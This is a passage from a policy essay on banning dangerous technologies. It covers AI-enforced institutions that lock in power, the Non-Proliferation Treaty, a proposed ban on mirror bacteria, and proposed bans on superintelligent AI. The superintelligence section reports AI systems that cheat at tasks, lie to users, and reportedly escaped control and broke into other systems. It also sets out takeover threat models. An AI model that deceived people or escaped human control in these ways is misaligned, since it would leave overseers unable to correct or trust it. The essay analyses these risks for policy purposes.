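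The essay's alternative is to let technology develop widely and quickly, on the assumption that almost every dangerous invention has an antidote. In the earlier example, terrorists can make a germ in twenty years and the vaccine arrives ten years later. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would shrink to five years, and the chance of an attack before the vaccine arrived would fall from 18 per cent to about 10. This would be a real gain, and it would require no policing. But the danger would also begin ten years sooner, and if no vaccine is possible, that would be the only effect of faster research.

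One reader objected in the online discussion that the essay exaggerates Bostrom's recommendations, because he recognizes many other remedies, such as better vaccines. This is largely fair, although Bostrom does say that intense surveillance and effective global governance together would protect against most dangerous discoveries. The essay also accepts that moderate oversight of nuclear and biological technology could be useful, so its practical disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than it looks. Its argument about incentives still matters, because it applies to any enforcer powerful enough to be hard to remove.

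### How enforcement could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan has asked whether past totalitarian governments were bound to fall or whether the rest of us were just lucky. In extracts from a draft chapter on Econlib (2005), he points out that Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Succession is therefore the critical moment for such a regime. To keep up with freer countries, it has to expose its future leaders to outside influences, and they may lose faith in the system. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to keep up with. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

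Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for uniting the world. In a passage from his published chapter on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower, since most long-lasting tyrannies would eventually end. Both estimates are guesses, and they differ slightly in what they cover, because a regime could last for a thousand years and then fall. But Caplan is surely right that the existence of other countries matters. As the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out, people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

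Caplan also thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. He observes that many countries became rich in the twentieth century without waging a "total war" on poverty. This is a good argument against drastic action on slow problems, but a much weaker one against drastic action to stop a germ that could kill a billion people within months.

Most enforcement would fall far short of totalitarianism, but even a modest yearly risk of abuse can become serious if the enforcers stay long enough. Suppose a germ has a one-in-500 chance each year of causing a catastrophe until a vaccine is ready in thirty years. Suppose also that strict enforcement removes this danger, but the enforcers have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of seizing power for good. If the two disasters are equally bad, enforcement is worthwhile for thirty years, because it prevents a risk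 of 5.8 per cent and creates one of 3.0 per cent. If the enforcers stay for two hundred years, the risk they create rises to 18 per cent, while the risk they prevent stays at 5.8 per cent. The enforcers would probably know more than anyone else about whether the danger had passed, but they could lose their jobs if they said it had.

Human institutions tend to change or decay over the centuries, which limits the harm they can do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do all the work an institution needs to survive, could remove this limit. An institution could store its aims digitally and keep copies in many places, so that they did not change from one generation to the next. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction. AI systems would do the work without the desire for status or survival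 that distracts human officials. If their values began to drift, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original system, or let many copies with different experiences vote.

If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building forbidden weapons or a rival institution. They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. The institution would need AI systems that reliably pursue the aims their designers intended, which nobody yet knows how to build.

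Wei Dai, a commenter on their summary, warned that if all the AI systems shared a flaw in their reasoning, a persuasive but mistaken argument could lead them to pursue something the founders never intended. Systems enforcing a ban on engineered germs might conclude that a new vaccine was a weapon, for example, and a vote would not reveal the mistake because every copy would agree. The institution could try to prevent this by forbidding any reasoning that might change its values, but Finnveden and colleagues observe that this could halt progress in philosophy, which would deprive later generations of far more than a weapon. Still, some kinds of stability may be crucial for preserving liberal democracy, so making every institution easy to overturn would be a mistake.

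MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that two countries could design their automated armies so that each could verify that the other's was bound by a treaty. Alternatively, a third party could supply AI "treaty bots" to enforce it. Either arrangement could have been very useful against the Soviet Union's secret germ programme, because other governments would not have had to rely on Soviet promises. But such a treaty could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that a regime could keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies of a perfectly loyal system, making it less dependent on the loyalty of the next generation of officials.

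People can still break an unamendable clause in a constitution, but they might have no way of breaking a treaty that machines enforced. An obvious precaution is to have the machines stop enforcing it after a fixed term, such as twenty years, unless the governments of the day renew the agreement. The ban might then lapse by accident, but governments could guard against that by starting negotiations years before the term ended, whereas they might have no remedy against a system that nobody could switch off.

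### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and unequal denial

A ban can also be unfair from the start because it exempts some countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), the treaty has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and all four now have nuclear weapons. The treaty required its members to decide after twenty-five years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

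A woman born in France in 1996 and a woman born in Indonesia that year had no say in the treaty, and neither did anything to deserve her country's place in it. The Frenchwoman can vote for a party that would keep her country's nuclear weapons or one that would give them up. The Indonesian can at most press her government to leave the treaty, which a member may do on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

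The Indonesian woman seems to have a complaint that the Frenchwoman lacks. Indonesia is denied nuclear weapons on the grounds that they would endanger other people, but French weapons endanger other people too. A nuclear war between the armed states could kill her or ruin her country's harvests, and she cannot vote in any of those states. The treaty has probably made her safer, because Indonesia's neighbours have also renounced nuclear weapons, but people can benefit from an arrangement that treats them unfairly.

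It does not follow that Indonesia should have nuclear weapons. Suppose that each armed state has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of starting a nuclear war. The chance of at least one war in fifty years would be about 36 per cent with today's nine armed states and about 85 per cent with 38. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make governments more cautious, in which case the danger would grow more slowly. Unless that effect is very strong, spreading the weapons would treat states more equally by endangering everyone. The Indonesian's complaint is therefore best understood as an objection to the five states keeping their weapons, and the remedy is for them to disarm.

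Article VI was meant to answer this complaint by making the inequality temporary. It requires members to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and no penalty. Until 1995 the excluded states could threaten not to extend the treaty. They gave up that threat in return for political commitments, including a stronger system of reviews every five years. Their own obligation to forgo nuclear weapons was then extended indefinitely, even though disarmament still had no deadline.

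The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from a Cold War peak of about 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000, which is a real achievement but not disarmament. Recent review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have achieved very little. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) complains that the conference of April and May 2026, like those of 2015 and 2022, could not agree on a single substantive sentence about disarmament. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) finds that members still voice strong support for the treaty but do too little to carry it out. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear-weapon states for the draft's lack of meaningful new steps.

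According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the conference failed mainly over a draft paragraph that addressed Iran's failure to comply with the treaty and said Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Non-compliance is a good reason to inspect Iran more closely. But all the excluded members have already promised not to acquire these weapons, and singling out one country permanently would give future Iranians a grievance over what an earlier government did.

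A drafter who cannot avoid an unequal ban should at least give the exempt states deadlines for disarming. Enforcing those deadlines by letting the whole ban lapse would be risky, because that would also endanger the excluded states. A penalty that fell only on the exempt states, such as a payment for every warhead they kept after an agreed date, would be a more credible threat. But the armed states would have to accept it in advance, and in 1968 they almost certainly would have refused.

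### When enforcement becomes the greater danger

Surveillance that extends beyond the banned activity is the easiest warning sign to check. A camera around everyone's neck reveals almost everything they do, whereas screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences reveals what people are ordering. Drafters should be able to name the step in making the weapon that each power is meant to detect. Officials may also find new uses for a power later. A British law passed in 2000 regulated covert surveillance by the police, intelligence agencies and local councils. In 2008 the council in Poole used it to spy on a family for about three weeks to find out whether they lived in a school's catchment area.

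A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully. People watched under a ban on a catastrophic weapon might have no such remedy, because the enforcers would say the evidence could teach somebody to build it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but judges with security clearance could still examine the evidence. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system needs permission from several independent bodies to operate and shows officials only the information they need. This would make it harder for one corrupt agency to abuse the system, but it would not help much if all the bodies shared an exaggerated fear. Outside reviewers should also report on whether the danger still exists, and the legislature should be able to close the agency if the danger has passed.

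Another bad sign is an enforcer who is allowed to keep what everybody else must give up. This is sometimes justified, as when a laboratory needs a virus to test a drug. But an exemption for weapons gives the enforcers the means to resist anyone trying to dismiss them, and their promise of restraint may be unreliable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it alone had very powerful AI. They point out that a penalty large enough to deter a country today may seem trivial once it has far more power, and that its intentions may change when its leaders do. Within a century, successors will have replaced all the enforcers who made the original promise.

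Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it extremely difficult or impossible for a country to abuse its power. An agency that enforced a ban on a germ could give such a guarantee by keeping only the few samples it needed for research, in a store that it could not open without outside inspectors. The agency could still secretly grow more of the germ, so the inspectors would also need the right to search its laboratories, as its own staff search other laboratories.

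## A worked judgement: mirror bacteria

If banning a whole technology in advance is ever justified, mirror bacteria ought to be one of the easier cases. Nobody has made one, and many of the scientists best placed to do so have asked that nobody ever does. No company sells anything that depends on them, and no army would have to give them up.

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Its molecules would fit one another, so on its own it would live much as an ordinary bacterium does. But they would often not fit the molecules of other creatures. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic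 biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to a left glove, which won't fit a right hand.

This misfit could protect the bacterium from its enemies. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted the breakdown that normally alerts the immune system, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. If it failed to recognize a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might multiply until it killed its host, and the same could happen in cattle or wheat. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to eat it. It could probably find food too, since many bacteria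 can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness.

A mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory. Evolution cannot produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse every molecule at once.

### The 2024 warning and what followed

Scientists had mentioned the danger as early as 1992, but funders kept supporting the idea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells.

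In December 2024 Adamala and 37 others published their warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of almost 300 pages. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some had spent years working towards the technology. Most said they had begun as sceptics. This makes the warning more credible than one from people who had nothing to lose by it, though their biology could still be wrong.

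They recommended that nobody be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for it, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. They judged that nobody would be able to create mirror life for at least a decade.

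*Danger in the mirror*, by the science editor Tom Ireland (2026), describes the meetings that followed, including discussions held by the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. At a 2025 conference on the future of biotechnology, participants signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a worldwide moratorium. In *Mirror Life* (2026), the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to agree on "red lines", though none of these statements is binding.

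Funders can do more, because researchers need their money. Several American funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for work towards mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

The closest thing to a binding rule came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who break the rule can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. But according to a footnote in the policy, stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. No government has yet outlawed the research by statute, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. A privately funded laboratory with no federal grants could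 therefore still legally try to make a mirror bacterium in the United States.

### What the critics dispute

The most direct challenge is to the size of the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that the evidence for immune evasion is not strong. In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He added that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be much less of a threat than drug-resistant germs.

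These points are serious, but they don't show that mirror bacteria would be safe. An immune system might react to a short chain in an experiment and still fail to clear a whole living bacterium. Antibiotics would help patients who could get them, but not forests or wild animals. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that a few existing antibiotics should work, but adds that mirror bacteria might become resistant to any treatment. Simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, also suggest that few existing antibiotics would work.

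There is less evidence about the immune system, and some signatories of the warning admit this. The biochemist Michael Kay, quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*, said there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively. A workshop at the US National Academies also found significant gaps in the evidence, including on how mirror organisms would compete with natural cells.

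People also disagree about where a ban should begin. Much of the dispute concerns the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure every cell uses to make proteins. Some scientists want to forbid it because it would bring mirror life closer. Others say it would make useful mirror molecules easier to produce and would still be far from a living cell. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning, argues that a ban that begins just short of catastrophe begins too late, since even a small breach would put the world at risk. Oehm co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, so he has a reason to want mirror molecules left unrestricted, but his argument is sound.

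*Mirror life* (2025), the UK Government's summary of an expert roundtable, describes the opposite mistake. A ban on everything called "mirror life", including single molecules, could stop useful work on medicines and materials.

### Danger to others and the choice of later people

A mirror bacterium that behaved as the warning describes would endanger everyone, and the crops and animals they live on. Hardly anyone would have agreed to the risk. In Bostrom's terms, the danger would begin as Type-0, because well-meaning researchers might accidentally release the bacterium while believing it safe. It would become Type-1 once the method was cheap and widely known. Skagen Ekeli's two conditions also seem to hold, since the bacterium would threaten people's basic physical needs and the warning rests on scientifically based scenarios, even if scientists dispute them.

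If Perrin is right, the victims would still be other people, but there might be few of them. The harm principle would then justify ordinary laboratory safety rules rather than a ban. So we can be confident about who would be at risk, but not about how much harm they would suffer.

The charge of paternalism is weak. Nobody wants mirror bacteria for private pleasure, and they could harm people who had no part in making them, such as a farmer whose wheat dies. The strongest version of the charge concerns timing. If the technology is twenty years away, people in the 2040s could decide for themselves with better evidence, so by Bengtson's second condition we may be taking over a choice they could easily make.

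But they may no longer find it easy by the 2040s. Laboratories are already eroding several of the possible lines by making larger mirror molecules, and Oehm points out that people who wait too long will have nothing left to discuss. A ban that later generations can lift also leaves the decision to them.

### What a narrow ban costs

People have suggested two practical uses for mirror bacteria: making mirror molecules, and serving as living treatments that the immune system would not attack. WHO thinks chemists could make enough of the molecules without the bacteria, and doubts that the treatments would work well. Biologists would also lose the chance to study a mirror cell, which Adamala told the *New York Times* would amount to "a second tree of life" (Zimmer 2024). That loss is real, but it hardly compares with a risk to everyone's food.

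With a benefit this small, a ban can be right even if the danger is unlikely. If we change the earlier worked example so that harmless mirror bacteria are worth only 1 unit instead of 100, while harmful ones still do 1,000 units of harm, making them is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in 1,001. A sceptic would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that they are harmless. These values are invented, and a benefit of 10 would raise the limit to about 1 per cent. Even then, Perrin's doubts would defeat the case for a ban only if they were strengthened to something close to proof.

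Starting early further reduces what people lose from the ban. If nobody could make a mirror bacterium before 2036, a ban that begins in 2026 would deprive people only of preparatory research in its first ten years. If experiments showed in 2031 that the danger was negligible, a legislature could lift the ban before anyone had gone without a medicine because of it. A ban imposed after 2036 might close factories and put their staff out of work, and the owners would fight it. Collingridge's difficulty, that early control relies on poor information, matters less when a mistaken ban would do so little harm.

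This argument applies only to the organism and the parts useful mainly for making it. A ban on mirror ribosomes would sacrifice more benefits, since they might make medicines cheaper. For them, a moratorium of a few years followed by a review seems better than an open-ended ban, because researchers could use the time to run the missing experiments.

### How long the barrier can hold

Mirror bacteria are still very difficult to make. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that it would take ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, James Smith, who directs the fund that now organizes many of the discussions, put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service reports that success within a decade would take funding like that of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.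 A lone terrorist could not afford any of these sums, but many governments could.

The barrier is also getting lower. In July 2026, Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported, Adamala's own team announced simple synthetic cells that feed, grow and reproduce. These cells have ordinary handedness, and the warning exempted much such research because of its value to basic science. But progress in making ordinary cells from scratch also brings mirror cells closer. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that artificial intelligence may also speed up the design work. It would be unwise to count on having thirty years, or even ten, before mirror bacteria can be made.

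A ban on mirror bacteria has some advantages over the effort to keep people from obtaining smallpox. There are no stocks to destroy, no forgotten vials and no patients from whom anyone could take a sample. Nobody has shown that a mirror bacterium can live, and a demonstration would encourage others to try to make one. A state looking for a weapon would have little reason to choose one that might ruin its own harvests, but that risk might not deter Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if they died too.

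The ban's great weakness is that a single failure could be permanent. Researchers could design a bacterium that needed a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but accidents happen, and other people could copy the work without the safeguard. People also can't just wait for a defence. According to the technical report, as Hanks quotes it, viruses designed to attack mirror bacteria have "little realistic prospect" of averting the large-scale harm. The ban therefore has to work almost perfectly for as long as the danger lasts, and no ban on a germ has yet worked that well.

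### What would justify reopening the question

The warning allows the question to be reopened if there is compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. That is a sensible test, but the warning does not specify who should judge the evidence or how much would be enough.

The small benefit means that the judges would have to be very reliable. Take the earlier formula for a reviewed ban, with a benefit of 1, a loss of 1,000, a 20 per cent chance that mirror bacteria are uncontrollable, and a delay that costs a tenth of the benefit. Review is then worth

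0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × *e* × 1,000 = 0.72 − 200*e*.

This is above zero only if *e* is below 0.0036, so reviewers could approve no more than about one in every 280 dangerous organisms. In the original example they could miss more than one in three. If new experiments first reduced the chance of danger to 1 per cent, reviewers could miss about one in eleven. It therefore makes sense to do the experiments long before anyone votes on lifting the ban.

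Much of this work can go ahead without a mirror bacterium. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants to scientists who test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. But scientists probably can't learn how mirror bacteria would fare in soil or seawater without making some, so the drafters should say what indirect evidence they would accept.

### What enforcement would need

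Enforcers could concentrate on the few companies able to supply long pieces of mirror DNA, and on laboratories with the money and skill to use them, without watching the whole population. One proposal would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not anything resembling a whole genome. This would restrict very little legitimate work, and inspectors checking the orders would learn almost nothing about anyone's private life.

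The harder task is to cover everybody who might try. National laws would have to apply to privately funded research, and enough countries would have to pass them that scientists could not just move elsewhere. Some experts suggest using the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectors, and most people who might make a mirror bacterium would not intend it as a weapon. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. With a public ban, they would at least know that this was prohibited.

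The American policy places its narrow ban on mirror organisms in a footnote to much broader rules on dangerous pathogens, and even supporters of tighter control find the policy's wording vague. Forty research projects that officials halted in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Opponents of the broad rules may try to repeal the whole policy, including the ban on mirror organisms. A short separate statute would be easier to defend. Congress could still keep the present policy's useful requirement that officials review it at least every four years.

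### What would change the verdict

The case for a narrow ban is strong, and most of it does not depend on who is right about immune systems. Mirror bacteria offer little that people cannot get in other ways, the danger would fall on people who never agreed to it, and an early ban would disrupt almost nobody. The disputed biology does affect how severe the penalties should be and which earlier steps towards the organism should also be banned. If the warning is right, banning mirror ribosomes is a precaution that gives up little, but if Perrin is right, it could deprive patients of medicines for no good reason.

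The ban would be harder to defend if an important medicine could be made only in mirror cells, or if independent teams found that the immune systems of many different species recognized mirror molecules and dealt with them easily. Finding such immunity in humans alone would not be enough, because people who never fell ill could still starve if mirror bacteria destroyed their crops.

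## A worked judgement: superintelligent AI

A ban on superintelligence could deprive people of cures for most diseases, whereas they would lose very little from a narrow ban on mirror bacteria. Several of the world's richest companies are already competing to build a superintelligent system, so legislators have missed the chance to act before an industry existed, yet they still know little about what they would be forbidding.

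The main fear is that nobody could control a superintelligence. Engineers train AI systems through an automated process instead of writing their aims line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why a trained system made a particular choice or how it will act in unfamiliar situations (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Some systems already cheat at tasks and lie to their users, despite their developers' efforts. A far more capable one might disable humanity to stop people from building rivals, or destroy what people need to live while pursuing some other aim. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims its designers intend.

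Estimates of the danger vary. Scher and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put it at 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nobody can check these figures against experience, but they are not just outsiders' fears, since Amodei is himself trying to build the technology.

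### What the proposals would leave to later people

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, also published a poll of American adults in which 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was provably safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. Since the 64 per cent includes people who would never lift a ban, the poll is good evidence of support for one now but weak evidence about when the public would want it to end.

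Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into effect. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The newer one is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have spent years solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligent AI. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but only an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could amend the treaty, and it would have to do so by consensus.

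In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the same institute, argue for a global ban on superintelligence. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has unlimited duration, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. According to Bostrom, they also suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity through the transition. A treaty with no end date can therefore be a way to delay a technology, provided its drafters state what must happen before the ban ends.

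Two bills from September 2026 come closer to permanently denying superintelligence to later generations. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with no stated condition for lifting the ban, and pause other advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has no expiry date and no procedure for lifting its prohibition, although a later parliament could repeal it by an ordinary vote.

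Other proposals set an end date or limit computing power. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. A date is easy to understand and hard to extend unnoticed, but nobody knows whether researchers will have solved the problem by then. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has argued for legal limits on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI. Governments can raise such limits in small steps, so later generations would not face a single all-or-nothing choice about a ban.

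| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues | Very large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Agreement of the executive council, once the danger has passed |
| Sanders and Casar | Systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Repeal |
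| ControlAI | Systems able to overpower or evade the British state | Repeal |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence before 2040 | The date |

None of these has much official support. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed his bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and reported that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, but such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Leaders at the United Nations called that month for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre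 (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls but said the situation needed practical solutions.

### Danger to people who never agreed

An uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who have never used a computer. In Bostrom's classification it could be a Type-0 danger, because well-meaning developers might launch it after mistakenly judging it safe. It is also close to Type-2a, because companies and states may keep developing it for fear that a less careful rival will build it first. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for taking part in the race.

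It is more debatable whether the danger rests on scientifically based scenarios, as Skagen Ekeli requires. Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and broke into other companies' systems. In one case, more than a thousand OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. This is an advocate's summary, and breaking into a computer is very different from killing everyone. But these cases show that developers can lose control of systems much weaker than the one they hope to build. That seems enough to meet the condition, though not to establish how large the risk is.

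### Controlled and uncontrolled AI

Sanders said he wanted to ban systems that humanity cannot fully control. A law that banned only those systems would deny later generations almost nothing. Once someone learned to control superintelligence, the law would allow the controlled kind, and hardly anyone would want the uncontrolled kind except the few who would destroy civilization. The law would need no separate reopening condition, because its definition of the banned systems would already contain one.

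The two bills define superintelligence by its abilities instead. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would ban even a perfectly obedient system and, read literally, might ban some that companies already sell. ControlAI's definition is narrower, covering only systems that could seriously damage national security by subverting the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. But good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be a defence. Both bills would therefore still apply to developers who had solved the problem that justified the legislation.

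It makes sense to define a ban by abilities because inspectors can test what a system can do, whereas a loss of control may become obvious only when it is too late to respond. A controlled system can also be dangerous. Scher and colleagues fear that between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence, which would give them unprecedented power over everyone else. A ban on only uncontrollable systems would miss this danger. It would be better to forbid systems with dangerous abilities unless an independent body had certified that people could control them and that those in control answered to the public. Later generations would then keep the useful version of the technology, provided somebody could certify it honestly.

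The charge of paternalism is fairly weak against a ban of this kind, partly because there may be little time to decide. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI automating its own research range from 2028 to 2033. By those dates, a child born in 2026 would be seven at most, so the ban would not take away a choice she could easily make herself. The charge is stronger against a permanent ban, which would still bind her at forty, when she might understand the technology far better than its opponents did.

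### Choices that superintelligence would take away

Building superintelligence would also be a decision on behalf of later people, and probably a harder one to reverse. If the system escaped control, they might have no say over their future, or might never exist. If it served a small group, that group might never lose power. Even a well-governed superintelligence might leave people so dependent on it that they could not realistically switch it off.

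It could also give people many new choices, as Schmidt says of advanced AI in general. Someone with three centuries of healthy life could have several careers and see her great-great-grandchildren grow up. But the case for generational sovereignty favours delay on this point, because the people of 2060 could still build superintelligence if those of 2030 had not, whereas they might be unable to remove one that already existed.

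It does not favour delay without limit, because people who die in the meantime never get the benefits. A man who is 75 in 2030 will probably not live to 2060. Any defence of a ban has to weigh the loss to him, since he could fairly object that the ban protects his grandchildren's choices while ending his own.

### How long to wait

Bostrom takes that loss seriously in a 2026 paper. In his simplest comparison, which considers only life expectancy, launching now is better than never launching if the risk is below about 97 per cent. He also calculates how long people alive today should wait while safety research reduces the risk.

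Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, which he sets at 1 in 40, and let *m*₁ be the chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. Let *P* be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which research is reducing that risk. Waiting a little longer increases life expectancy as long as

*rP* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *P*).

The term *rP* is the gain from a safer launch, and *m*₁ allows for the time people live through while they wait. Against these stands the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. It follows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

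*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom's formula gives these delays, in years:

| Risk today | Research cuts risk by 5% a year | By 20% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | launch now | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Risk that remains when a wait ends | 32% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

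Long delays make sense in this model only when the danger is great and research is slow but still useful. If research cut an 80 per cent risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay would fall from 18 years to about 14, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. A smaller benefit from success also justifies a longer delay. If success added only twenty years of life, a 20 per cent risk that fell by a fifth each year would justify waiting 8 years instead of 3.2.

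The more elaborate versions of Bostrom's model allow for people who care less about the distant future, which usually lengthens the delay, and for a better quality of life after launch, which shortens it. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier. They argue that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. Bostrom's pause may be more productive for safety research, but it takes place when a theft or a broken promise could do the most harm.

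### What the model leaves out

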